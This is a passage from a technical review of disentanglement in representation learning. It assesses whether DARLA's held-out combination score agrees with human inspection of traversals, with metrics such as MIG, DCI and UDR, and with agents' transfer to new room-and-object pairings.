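
For a perfect code, all the results coincide and the score is 0. Most common VAE methods did not learn such codes, but a VAE that also received some labelled transformations did. Unlike the DARLA test, the score requires knowing how each picture was transformed. The published implementation covers only rotations and other cyclic changes.

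### Nonlinear codes in recent models

The large vision models studied in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) divide an image into small patches and give each one a representation. Li and colleagues trained probes on pairs of patches to predict whether both belong to the same object, and found that linear probes did this poorly.

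Their linear probe computes one weighted sum for each patch and adds the two sums. Suppose patches of one object have the value +1 and patches of another have −1. The total is then +2 or −2 for a pair from the same object and 0 for a pair from different objects. Logistic regression failed on this same code above. Multiplying the two values solves the problem, since the product is +1 for the same object and −1 for different ones.

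A quadratic probe, which uses such products, reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, an image model from Meta, clearly outperforming the linear probe. Always answering "different" gives 72.6%, and a threshold on the distance between the two representations gives 77.2%. Removing the information the quadratic probe used made the model worse at separating objects and at its original training task. This suggests that the model uses this information, so the probe probably did not work out the answer entirely by itself.

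In another case, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a language model begins its answer, whether the answer will be correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a neural network had 0.76. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing.) But when the probes had to predict the success rate as a number, high reasoning effort reduced the performance of the neural network more than that of the linear probe. The information may therefore have become harder to extract in general, not just harder for a linear probe.

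Researchers have also found days of the week arranged in circles and numbers arranged in spirals, according to the survey by Lee and colleagues. These representations count as nonlinear because no single direction represents the concept, yet a linear probe can still identify each of the seven days on a circle. A linear probe can also fail to read features that a model represents linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from readability by a linear probe, and proves that nonlinear decoding can achieve more even when the representation is a plain sum of features. The distinction matters most when a model packs many features into few dimensions.

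Such cases seem to be a minority in language models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried several decoders on 72 pairings of a model and a task. The model's own output layer, which is linear, could decode the answer from the internal representation in 61 of them. Only a neural network probe succeeded in 5 more, and no decoder succeeded in another 5. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which looked for signs of student misconceptions in language models, neural network probes scored lower than linear ones in 11 of 12 comparisons and were never more than 0.012 better. However, the larger probes may have overfitted, since one of the datasets had only 565 examples.

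## Does the score agree with what people see?

Higgins and colleagues report that their score was "highly correlated" with disentanglement as judged by eye. They also used visual inspection to choose β for DARLA, so its encoder counts as disentangled largely because it looked disentangled to them.

### How the inspection works

The method uses latent traversals, which are rows of decoded images made by changing one latent while the others stay fixed.

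1. Count each model's informative latents. A latent is informative if the standard deviation that the encoder gives for it is below 0.75 on average. An unused latent stays at the reference value of 1.
2. Group the models by this count.
3. Encode several seed images. For each one, move a single latent up to three standard deviations from its average mean, hold the others at their encoded values, and decode the results.
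4. Look at whether each latent controls a single interpretable factor.

The grouping presumably prevents comparisons between models that store more and models that store less. The threshold is fairly lenient. If a latent's values follow the reference distribution across all frames, a standard deviation of 0.75 corresponds to about 0.4 bits of information, less than the 1 bit needed to record which of two rooms is present.

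Visual inspection is slow because someone has to look at a row of pictures for each latent and seed image. DARLA's disentangled encoder had 20 informative latents, so five seed images would give 100 rows for that one model. *Disentangling by Factorising* calls the method subjective and too time-consuming, since a thorough check would cover several images, random seeds and stages of training, but it was the only option at the time for data without labelled factors. According to Carbonneau and colleagues, researchers originally evaluated disentanglement this way and still do. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024), for example, counts a latent as well disentangled if moving it changes only one meaningful factor.

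### Three traversals

The evidence for the correlation is a figure showing traversals from three models with low, middling and high scores. Each row shows the effect of changing the latent that corresponds to the room. In the low-scoring model the room changes, but other objects also appear and a blue hat changes shape. In the middling model the type of object changes along with the room. In the high-scoring model very little changes except the room.

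This is the right order, but three models would be in it by chance one time in six. That figure assumes that someone picked the models before looking at their traversals. If ten models had scores unrelated to how their traversals look, there would be a 99.5% chance of finding three among them in the right order. There is no sign that Higgins and colleagues searched for such a trio, but they do not explain how they chose these three.

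It is also unclear why one latent in DARLA's entangled encoder counts as "the room latent", since every latent changed both the surroundings and the objects. The figure covers one latent per model, whereas the score also depends on how well a probe can identify the object.

Higgins and colleagues claim a high correlation but give no coefficient for it (the one in their paper compares the score with the agents' rewards). They do not state how many models they inspected, how many people judged them, or whether the judges knew the scores. A judge who knows that a model scored badly may look harder for flaws. A few extreme models can also produce a high correlation on their own. A badly entangled model is easy to tell from a good one, but a score is most useful for choosing between models that are closer together. The figure illustrates the claim and makes it plausible, but does not test it.

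### Why the two could agree, and where they part

For β-VAEs, the score plausibly agrees with what people see, because the latents tend to line up with the factors. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey et al., 2019) uses earlier theory to explain why. The VAE's penalty and its separate noise for each latent push the decoder to act locally like principal component analysis, so different latents change the picture in perpendicular directions. Factors that affect the pixels by different amounts then tend to get different latents. If the room has its own latent, people see only the room change when that latent is varied, and a linear probe can read the room without interference from the object.

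Outside this case, the score and what people see can disagree in either direction. A rotated code looks entangled because each latent changes both room and object, but it can still get a perfect score.

The opposite happens with the β-VAE that left out the objects. Changing its room latent would change only the room, because the decoded pictures have no objects in them. The traversal would look as clean as the best one in the figure, but the object probe would have no information about the objects to use. A viewer would notice the problem only by comparing the decoded pictures with the original frames.

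Traversals also depend on the decoder, which the probe ignores, so two models with identical encoders could have different traversals. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) turns traversals into a table of how strongly each feature responds to each latent, and describes this as a "decoder-mediated" analysis. Higgins and colleagues (2016) noted that well-disentangled models often produce blurry reconstructions, while entangled ones often produce the sharpest. Blur can hide a small change in a hat's shape, so people may overrate the disentanglement of models with high β. Moving a latent by three standard deviations may also produce a combination of latent values that the encoder would never output for a real frame. Odd objects in the resulting picture could come from decoder errors on these unfamiliar inputs, which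 don't affect the probe because it only receives encodings of real frames.

A traversal changes one latent at a time, so a person viewing it can miss entanglement spread over several latents. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* criticises existing metrics for missing such entanglement because they also consider latents singly. Suppose a hat turns into a can only when two latents are both high. If both are low in the seed image, neither traversal turns the hat into a can, and both latents look disentangled.

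### When researchers check other scores by eye

Several groups have compared traversals with standard metrics and found that a model can score well without looking disentangled. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) found almost perfect scores on the β-VAE metric for models of hearts, ovals and squares, but on inspection, generally only two of the five latents were well learnt, and even those might have been entangled. *Disentangling by Factorising* shows a model that got a perfect score on a metric with a linear classifier even though it used three latents for horizontal position, vertical position and size and ignored orientation. DARLA's score similarly fails to measure factors without labels.

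*A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics* (2019) compared six kinds of VAE on five metrics. The β-TCVAE scored slightly better than the others, but the traversals suggested that none of the six was truly disentangled. DIP-VAE-II scored poorly but had promising traversals and the fewest unused latents. The search over settings was limited and training times were short, so the study is better evidence about the metrics than about which kind of VAE is best.

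Duan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on DARLA, made a larger comparison. They proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), a score that needs no labels, and applied it to 5,400 models. They assumed that disentangled VAEs trained on the same data learn the same latents, apart from their order and sign, while entangled VAEs learn different ones.

To compute the score, they trained many copies of each model from different random starting points and measured how strongly each latent in one copy matched each latent in another. For each informative latent, they squared the strength of its best match and divided by the sum of the strengths of all its matches. They averaged these ratios over the informative latents to score each pair of copies, then took the median over a model's pairs as its final score.

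If two copies have the same two latents, each latent matches one latent in the other copy at 1 and the other at 0, so the UDR score is 1. If one copy is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other, every match is about 0.71 and the score falls to 0.71²/(0.71 + 0.71), or about 0.35. UDR therefore depends on the choice of axes, like traversals and unlike DARLA's score.

Duan and colleagues found that UDR agreed better than the supervised metrics with how disentangled models looked in traversals. In one example, a β-VAE looked clearly more disentangled than a TC-VAE. The two scored 0.751 and 0.774 on the FactorVAE metric, but 0.607 and 0.444 on UDR. They also found models that looked well disentangled despite poor DCI scores, and models that looked entangled despite good ones.

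Part of this check was stronger than DARLA's, because the researchers drew three models at random from each class and each band of UDR scores. The high-scoring models had similar, interpretable latents, while the low-scoring ones were hard to interpret. But the researchers were again judging their own method, without independent raters.

### Studies with independent participants

The most useful human study is *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, by Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021). They knew of no earlier work comparing disentanglement metrics with human understanding. They tested whether people recruited online could make sense of a model's latents, using three models of the hearts, ovals and squares. These were an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a decoder whose five inputs were the true factors. If a task measures understanding, people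 should do best with the third.

In the first task, participants saw a picture and judged whether a particular latent was low, medium or high, using traversals of that latent as a guide. In the second, called interactive reconstruction, they moved sliders for all five latents until one picture matched another to within 90%. They could skip a question after 30 seconds without success. Fifteen people did each task, each working with all three models.

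| Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Correct answers with traversals | Pictures matched with sliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 56% | 15% |
| VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 73% | 51% |
| True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60% | 75% |

With traversals, people did only slightly better on the true factors than on the autoencoder, a difference well within chance. With sliders, the gap was 60 points and remained significant after correction for the study's 435 tests. The slider results also ranked the models in the same order as DCI and MIG. Ross and colleagues found that order again with a second dataset of curves, where participants matched 34%, 63% and 83% of the targets. This is modest support for the metrics, since two of the three models were deliberate extremes.

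The traversal task failed partly because of the pictures. A rotation close to zero looks the same as one close to a full turn, so "low" and "high" were nearly indistinguishable for a perfectly disentangled latent. People also struggled with horizontal position, apparently because the row of images ran in the same direction as the movement. In a pilot study, participants said they matched pictures without trying to work out what the latent meant. In a version of the task that used example pictures instead of traversals, the autoencoder of the curves beat the true factors, 81% to 65%.

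DARLA's researchers may still have read their traversals correctly. They were experts, and they asked whether a latent changes only one thing, rather than whether its value is low or high. The second question could be easy even for a latent that mixes room and object, because its two ends look so different. But the study shows that static traversals can give a poor idea of how well people understand a model, and that details such as the layout of a row affect people's answers.

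One participant in the pilot found two of the VAE's sliders confusing because they moved the shape "in the diagonal way", which led to more trial and error. A linear probe would have no such trouble if the two sliders were simply a rotation of horizontal and vertical position, because it can use any direction in the latent space, not just individual latents. But these sliders also acted nonlinearly, which might have reduced a probe's accuracy.

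Ross and colleagues then had 105 people do the slider task with models of handwritten digits, 15 for each of seven models. Using models with five latents, people matched 38% of the targets with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE and 62% with a β-TCVAE. The best result, 73%, came from a model trained with the digit labels, which gave users a separate control for the digit. Methods that do well on disentanglement metrics for artificial data may therefore also help people with real images. However, these digits have no complete set of true factors, so Ross and colleagues could not compute DCI or MIG for these models. The task also depends on the decoder, since a model that can produce fewer kinds of picture gives users less to search through. This cannot explain all of the results, because the true-factor model of the curves reproduced every curve exactly and people still did best with it.

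No study appears to have compared held-out combination accuracy with human ratings. A suitable test would need labelled factors, independent judges who don't know the scores, and enough models to estimate the correlation precisely. If the correlation were 0.8 across 20 models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92. With three models, the usual formula gives no interval. The models should include some with rotated codes and some whose encoders lost an object, because β-VAEs that differ only in β may not show where the score and the ratings disagree.

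### Recent substitutes for human judges

There also seems to be no study from 2024 to 2026 that compares human ratings with disentanglement metrics. The closest is *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), in which 14 annotators reviewed 266 samples. They looked at word clouds of concepts found in a language model and guessed whether the model had labelled a text as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's label 78% of the time with the proposed method and 54% with clustering. They also agreed with each other more when using the proposed method, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86 against 0.59. The study tests whether people can use a concept to predict a model's behaviour and doesn't use a disentanglement metric.

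Other researchers have replaced people with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *DUNE* (2026) had three such models choose the more coherent of two grids, each showing the nine images that most strongly activate a unit. Each model made 19,800 comparisons to rank 12 methods, far more than a small team could make by eye. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) uses a vision-language model to propose factors for unlabelled images and then label the images. Such labels, if accurate, could extend DARLA's test to photographs whose factors nobody has recorded.

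How well such models agree with people depends on the question. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared one with human annotators who judged edited images. In four of five experiments with three annotators each, the model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. The exception involved objects that still had the shape of a baseball bat. The annotators no longer recognised a bat in 114 of these stick-like objects, but the model labelled 53 of the 114 a clear bat. If a hat changes shape as the room changes, a judge of traversals likewise has to decide whether it is still a hat.

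## Does the score agree with disentanglement metrics?

Higgins and colleagues never compared their score with a disentanglement metric, and no later study seems to have computed MIG, DCI or SAP alongside the exact DARLA test. Several studies have compared such metrics with similar tests, but their results conflict. The main comparisons date from 2020 to 2023, and recent papers mostly cite them instead of repeating them.

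### Random splits

The question came up early in research on emergent languages, the codes that neural networks develop to communicate with each other. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained one network to describe an input with two to four attributes as a string of symbols, and another to reconstruct the input from the string. They held out 10% of the attribute combinations. One of their three metrics, positional disentanglement, works much like MIG. For each position in the string, it measures how much the symbol reveals about each attribute, then subtracts the second-highest value from the highest.

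At least one metric correlated significantly with accuracy on the held-out combinations in only 4 of 141 settings, about as many as chance would produce at the threshold of p < 0.01. But most settings had only ten pairs of trained networks, so a correlation had to reach nearly 0.8 to count as significant. Across all settings, 90% of the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5 had more than 80% accuracy on the held-out combinations. In one setting, languages with over 98% accuracy had scores as low as 0.02. Disentangled languages therefore usually generalised, but so did many languages that weren't disentangled.

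*Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, 2022) made a similar comparison for images. It used dSprites, the set of hearts, ovals and squares, and MPI3D-Real, about a million photographs of a robot arm. The models were β-VAEs, β-TCVAEs (which raise only the weight on total correlation) and autoencoders whose encoder passes the decoder a message of discrete symbols.

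1. Put a random 10% of the images in the training set and the rest in the test set. Each image shows a different combination of all the factors.
2. Train the encoder on the training images without labels, using three random seeds per setting, and freeze it.
3. Fit linear readouts to 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled training images.
4. Test the readouts on the other 90% of the images.

Raising β increased the disentanglement scores, more clearly on dSprites than on the photographs, but it lowered accuracy on new combinations, which was usually highest at β = 0. SAP, IRS, DCI and MIG therefore correlated negatively with accuracy or not at all, except for a weak positive correlation for DCI on the photographs.

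The latents were also worse inputs for a linear readout than the layers on either side of them. For a β-VAE with β = 0 on dSprites, the classification accuracies were as follows:

| Layer | Labelled training images | All images the encoder trained on | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the latents | 99.9% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Latents | 73.3% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| After the latents | 100% | 98.7% | 97.9% |

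The readout from the latents failed on more than a quarter of the images it was trained on, so most of its errors had nothing to do with new combinations. Xu and colleagues tested whether it failed because it was linear by replacing the latents with the squares of the true factor values. A linear readout still reached 94.7%, and they concluded that linear readouts would have been adequate if the latents had been disentangled. But the factor values in dSprites are never negative, so squaring them keeps them in order. The check doesn't rule out codes where order is lost, such as a latent that is 0 for one value of a factor and either 2 or −2 for another, on which a linear readout would fail completely.

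Boosted trees, which can fit nonlinear relations, raised accuracy on the labelled images from 73% to 99%, but only from 71% to 76% on new combinations, and a higher β still made results worse. The best results came from the autoencoders with discrete messages. A linear readout from the layer after the message was 99.9% accurate on new combinations, although a readout from the message itself was only 39% accurate.

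One important way this test is easier than DARLA's is that its training set includes every pair of shape and size. The reduced version of dSprites has 18 such pairs, with 10,240 images each, so a random 10% sample contains about 1,000 images of each pair. A "new combination" is therefore a familiar pair in a position or at an angle that the training set lacks for that pair. DARLA's object probe, by contrast, is trained without any images of a hat in the green room. The accuracy that Xu and colleagues measured is closer to ordinary test accuracy with few labels.

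### Leaving out a pair of shape and size

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, found the opposite when they left out every image with a chosen pair of shape and size. They trained the encoder and the probe on the remaining images, then tested the probe on the ones left out. They did this for five pairs in dSprites, six in MPI3D and eight in 3DShapes, a set of rendered rooms that each contain one coloured object.

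The paper also proposes two metrics, one of which is single-neuron classification. It matches every factor to a different latent, measures how accurately that latent alone predicts the factor, and rescales the result so that chance is 0. Older metrics such as MIG can match two factors to the same latent. Suppose one latent reveals both the room and which of two objects is present, each with 75% accuracy, while a second latent is noise. MIG is then 0.19 and single-neuron classification is 0.25. If the second latent learns to reveal the object with 70% accuracy, the code comes closer to having one latent per factor. Single-neuron classification rises to 0.45, but MIG falls to 0.13 because it measures the gap between the two most informative latents for each factor, and that gap has shrunk for the object.

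Their other metric, neuron knockout, is the difference in accuracy between two small neural networks trained to predict a factor, one from all latents and the other from all but the matched latent. It can therefore detect when several other latents jointly encode the factor.

The table shows their results for 3DShapes, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. "Network" is a small neural network used as a probe.

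| Encoder | Shape: random test set, network | Shape: new pair, network | Shape: new pair, linear | Size: random test set, network | Size: new pair, network | Size: new pair, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 96.3 | 33.0 | 13.7 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 24.6 |
| β-TCVAE | 96.5 | 29.4 | 4.0 | 96.8 | 77.5 | 58.3 |
| FactorVAE | 89.5 | 0.9 | 10.4 | 95.7 | 6.4 | 33.8 |
| PartedVAE | 93.5 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 95.9 | 19.1 | 84.2 |
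| PartedVAE with some labels | 76.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 94.2 | 30.3 | 33.4 |
| WeakDE | 96.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 7.8 | 40.4 |

Accuracy fell sharply for every encoder when the pair was new. Even MTD, a model trained with full labels, fell from 100% to 0% on shape and from 100% to 0.5% on size. On dSprites, all six encoders in the table scored at chance on the factor the paper labels as shape. The shape and size labels may be swapped, though, because the columns for random test sets match the detailed results only if the two are switched.

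Mahon and colleagues considered whether the network had learned a shortcut, such as "this size is never a cube". They rejected this because linear probes, which they argue can't learn such a rule, did even worse. The linear probes did do worse when they had to get both factors right, but on single factors in 3DShapes they beat the network in 7 of 12 cases, so the network may have learned some shortcuts. A linear probe can also learn a shortcut. If the missing pair includes the largest size, the probe can treat a high value of the size latent as evidence against the shape in that pair. Scores below chance would be the clearest sign of a shortcut, but setting them all to 0 hides them.

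A simpler explanation for the linear results on dSprites is that the linear probe identifies shape poorly even on familiar pairs. On a random test set, a linear probe on the β-VAE identified the shape in only about 48% of images, where chance is 33%, while the network reached 99.6%. The linear probe's failure on new pairs is therefore almost no evidence about how the factors combine.

All the metrics correlated positively with the network's accuracy on new pairs, counting an answer as correct only if both factors were right.

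| Metric | All three datasets (18 points) | 3DShapes (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron classification | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Neuron knockout | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DCI informativeness | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| IRS | 0.11 | 0.67 |

These correlations suggest that some relation exists, but they can't establish which metric predicts accuracy best. Twelve of the 18 accuracies are below 2.5%, all from dSprites and MPI3D, so the first column largely reflects the difference between 3DShapes and the other datasets. With six points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0 to 0.98. The correlation for single-neuron classification on 3DShapes also depends on the PartedVAE that used labels. Without that model, it falls from 0.85 to about 0.43, while MIG's falls only to about 0.66.

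### Disentangled models that fail on new combinations

A correlation can be weak because few models in the sample are well disentangled. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with a wide range of DCI scores and varied how much they left out of training. They tested whether the models could reconstruct the images that had been left out.

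The easy version of the test divided dSprites into 243 cells and left out one, which contained ovals of a certain size and angle in one corner. All models redrew these ovals correctly, whatever the model's disentanglement score. A harder version left out every square in the right half of the picture, about a sixth of the dataset, and all models failed to redraw them. The entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew a different shape that had appeared there in the training data.

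A decoder given the true factor values instead of an encoder's latents also failed to reconstruct the missing pictures. A model trained to combine two pictures, for example by giving the object in one the shape of the object in the other, failed as well. Its disentanglement score was 0.71 in the harder version, but its reconstruction loss rose from 50 on training pictures to 346 on the missing ones.

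Such failures could come from either half of the model. Suppose a square appears on the right for the first time. In an encoder failure, the encoder gives it latents close to those of an oval on the right, so a probe for shape would predict "oval". In a decoder failure, the latents correctly record a square on the right, but the decoder has never drawn one there and draws an oval. DARLA's probe doesn't use the decoder, so the decoder's failure on perfect latents has no bearing on held-out combination accuracy.

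In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) avoided the decoder by training small networks to predict the factors from frozen latents. They compared 17 approaches, with and without labels, in more than 2,000 models. To test new combinations, they left one corner of the grid of factor values out of training, so the models had seen every value but none of the combinations in that corner. The models had moderate success on some artificial datasets, such as 3DShapes, but did much worse on realistic images and in harder tests.

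Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, then looked for encoder failures directly. They used the picture-combining task because it produces highly disentangled latents, with DCI-based scores typically above 0.95 in the models they show. They again left out the squares on the right, as well as pill-shaped objects in half the colours in 3DShapes, and plotted where the encoder placed these pictures. The encoder moved them towards combinations it had seen. The same happened when they trained an encoder to output the true factor values, which makes disentanglement part of the task, and when they trained one to work with a frozen decoder that had already seen every combination.

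The encoders did succeed on some pairs of factors. When Montero and colleagues left out rooms with a warm floor colour and a cold wall colour from training, the encoders still placed these rooms correctly in latent space. They also handled unseen combinations of shape and background colour. In both pairs, the two factors affect different pixels, so an encoder can learn to read each separately. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the encoder has to learn how they interact.

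DARLA's factors resemble the easy case, since the walls and the object mostly occupy different parts of the frame. An encoder trained on only the other seven combinations might therefore have represented a hat in the green room correctly. This inference is uncertain because DARLA's agents moved around and the object could cover much of the wall.

In a thesis on the symmetry-based VAE described earlier, Tonnaer found less severe encoder failures. In the harder tests, the decoder often failed to reconstruct unseen combinations, but the encoder often still arranged their representations in a way that reflected the underlying transformations. Poor reconstructions are therefore weak evidence about what a probe could recover from the encoder's output.

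### Perpendicular directions instead of single latents

Vafidis and colleagues found a stronger relation between geometry and transfer, using a measure that doesn't depend on individual latents. They measured the angle between the directions along which linear decoders read a point's two coordinates. The closer the angle was to 90 degrees, the better the decoders worked in the quadrant they weren't trained on.

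The angle between the coordinates' directions depended on how many classification tasks the network had to solve at once. In recurrent networks it approached 90 degrees only when the tasks far outnumbered the coordinates, while in transformers it did so with as many tasks as coordinates. More tasks also improved transfer, so the correlation between angle and transfer doesn't prove that perpendicular directions improve transfer. They could plausibly help, though, because a decoder for one coordinate picks up less interference from the other when the directions are perpendicular.

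Most units in these networks responded to both coordinates, so Vafidis and colleagues warn that metrics designed for one factor per unit may fail to detect disentanglement in networks that generalise well. The geometry associated with transfer in their networks is similar to the additive structure that Uselis and colleagues linked to accuracy in vision models.

Some evidence also supports the standard metrics. Uselis and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Abbasi and colleagues in which CLIP models that scored higher on DCI and similar disentanglement metrics were more accurate on unseen pairs of attribute and object. These models may differ in other ways, such as size and training data, which could affect both their metric scores and their accuracy.

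Research from 2025 and 2026 has added little direct evidence. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relation between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as unclear, citing Xu and Montero. *Support Operation Factorization* (2026) tests readouts of frozen vision encoders on held-out pairings, much as DARLA did, but relies on the older results for the link with disentanglement.

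*FlowComposer* (2026) reports a more direct experiment on recognising new pairs of attribute and object in photographs. Removing the module that separates attribute features from object features clearly lowered performance on all three datasets. Even with the module, the separation was far from complete, since a probe could still predict the object from the attribute features, and vice versa, far better than chance. Partial separation can therefore help, but the experiment compares two designs and doesn't test whether a higher score on a disentanglement metric predicts higher accuracy.

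### Why the results differ

DARLA was designed on the premise that separating the factors would let a simple rule carry over to new combinations. The negative results don't necessarily contradict this, because the studies differ from DARLA in what data the encoder was trained on, which properties the metrics score highly and how much information the latents keep.

DARLA's encoder had seen every combination, whereas the encoders in the studies by Montero, Mahon, Schott and Xu had not. An encoder can be well disentangled on familiar pictures and still misplace unfamiliar ones, and a metric computed on familiar pictures can't detect this. Such failures probably explain much of what Montero and colleagues found, and may explain some of the drop in the table for 3DShapes. They don't explain the results of Xu and colleagues. In their breakdown, the latents gave 70.9% on combinations the encoder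 had seen and 71.0% on new ones. The two figures are probably so close because their random split leaves similar pictures in the training set for almost every new combination.

The metrics also give higher scores to axis-aligned representations, although a linear probe doesn't need axis alignment. *Independent Density Estimation* (2025) tests a method that does need it, because its model assumes one factor per latent. The model's accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the rotation of the representation increased from 0 to 45 degrees, then recovered between 45 and 90 degrees as the axes lined up again. A linear probe with a rotation-invariant training rule would have scored the same at every angle. The low scores that MIG and DCI give to rotated codes could therefore hide a correlation between these metrics and the probe's accuracy, but they would not make it negative.

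Metrics can also be misleading when computed on only some of the combinations. Joshi and colleagues found that correlations between the factors themselves affect DCI disentanglement and MIG, and can be mistaken for entanglement. On the four training pairs of DARLA's split, the object determines the room. If one latent records the object and another the room, both reveal the room completely, so the gap for the room is 0. The gap for the object is 0.5, because the room latent reveals one of the object's two bits. MIG is then 0.25 for a perfectly disentangled code that would score 1 on all eight pairs. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem with their random split, and their metrics were similar on the training and test sets. Joshi and colleagues also found that both metrics need at least about 500 samples to be reliable.

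Loss of information best explains the negative correlations. Raising β can bring each remaining latent closer to encoding a single factor while the encoder drops details that a probe needs, so the metrics rise as accuracy falls. Xu and colleagues found that at higher β the layer before the latents gave the best readouts, as we would expect if the latents were discarding information that this layer still had. But they compared familiar and new combinations only at β = 0, so we can't tell from their results how much of the decline at higher β also occurs on familiar combinations. *FlowComposer* reports a similar effect on some datasets, where separating the features too aggressively made them less useful for predicting the attribute and the object.

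This would also explain why Mahon and colleagues found positive correlations. They ran most of their models at default settings, so the models differed in method and use of labels rather than across a range of β. DCI informativeness, which measures how well the factors can be predicted at all, correlated more strongly with accuracy on new pairs than DCI disentanglement did (0.74 against 0.47 on 3DShapes). With six models, that difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the results for β.

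DARLA's disentangled encoder also kept less information than the entangled one, but it was less likely to drop the objects because it wasn't trained with pixel error. The negative results for β-VAEs trained with pixel error may therefore not apply to it. To find out, researchers would have to train encoders like DARLA's on all combinations and compare the metrics with held-out accuracy among encoders with the same ordinary test accuracy.

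## Does the score predict behaviour in new situations?

Higgins and colleagues built their encoder so that an agent could cope with familiar objects in unfamiliar rooms. Across agents whose encoders they trained with different values of β, the score (accuracy on held-out combinations) correlated with reward in a new pairing of room and objects (r = 0.6, p < 0.001).

### Hats and cans in the pink room

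In each episode, the agent spent 60 seconds in a room with equal numbers of two kinds of object, either hats and cans or balloons and cakes. It gained a point for each can or balloon it collected and lost one for each hat or cake. During training, hats and cans appeared only in the green room, while balloons and cakes appeared in both the green and pink rooms. The test put hats and cans in the pink room and allowed no further training.

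The agent's training therefore covered six of the eight pairs of room and object. Every object appeared in at least one room, and balloons and cakes appeared in both, so the agent could learn from them that the walls don't affect the reward. The example split for the probes doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because each object appears in only one room. In this respect, the agent's task is easier than the test used to compute the score.

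The correlation comes from one type of agent, an episodic controller, which looks up similar past situations instead of learning a general rule.

1. It encodes the last four frames with the frozen encoder and joins the results into a single state of 256 numbers.
2. At the end of an episode, it stores the return (the discounted sum of later rewards) for each state and action. If the table already has an entry, it keeps the higher value.
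3. In a state $s$ that is not in the table, it finds the $k=10$ nearest stored states and estimates the value of each of its eight actions $a$ as

$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}Q(s_i,a).$$

4. It takes the action with the highest value.

The agent's behaviour thus depends on distances between representations. Rotating the latents doesn't change these distances, so the agent's reward, like the score, doesn't depend on axis alignment.

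Even so, an encoder can score well on the probes and lead to poor behaviour, or score badly and lead to good behaviour. Take the noiseless code from the discussion of splits, with a room latent at ±1 and one latent of length $s$ for each object, and ignore everything else in the picture. The agent faces a can in the pink room. The nearest stored can is in the green room, at a distance of 2, while balloons and cakes in the pink room are at a distance of $1.41s$. If $s=3$, the agent retrieves the green room's cans and correctly approaches. If $s=1$, it retrieves balloons and cakes, which are equally close and call for opposite actions. Yet on DARLA's example split, the probes' average accuracy is 100% at $s=1$ and 50% at $s=3$. Half of that average comes from the room probe, although the agent doesn't need to know which room it is in.

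### What a correlation of 0.6 supports

A correlation of 0.6 means a straight-line fit on the score accounts for 36% of the variance in reward. The published description doesn't give the number of agents, but a correlation of 0.6 needs about 27 independent points to reach p < 0.001. With 27 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.80. If several agents shared an encoder, the points weren't independent, and the interval should be wider.

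Higgins and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that disentanglement helps transfer. It is more direct evidence that the score predicts transfer, because the probes and the agent both had to apply what they had learned about objects to new pairs of room and object. We would expect some correlation between two such tests whether disentanglement or some other property of the encoder makes them easy.

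One such property is how much the encoder records about the objects. If it leaves them out, the probe can't identify the objects and the agent can't tell a can from a hat, so both do worse. Varying β is likely to produce such encoders. Higgins and colleagues don't report the correlation among encoders with the same ordinary test accuracy, which would have distinguished missing information from information that fails to carry over to unseen combinations.

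Their other comparisons make it less likely that this explanation is complete. The disentangled encoder kept less information than the entangled one, yet its agents earned significantly more in the new pairing. But this compares only two encoders, and the total amount of information doesn't measure how much of it concerned the objects.

The score also applies only while the encoder stays frozen, and is little help in predicting behaviour once further training changes it. When Higgins and colleagues let A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjust the disentangled encoder while learning the task, the agent earned much less reward in the new pairing than it did with the encoder frozen. With another algorithm, DQN, the agent with the adjusted encoder did very well, and they had no explanation for the difference.

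### Predicting factors under a shift

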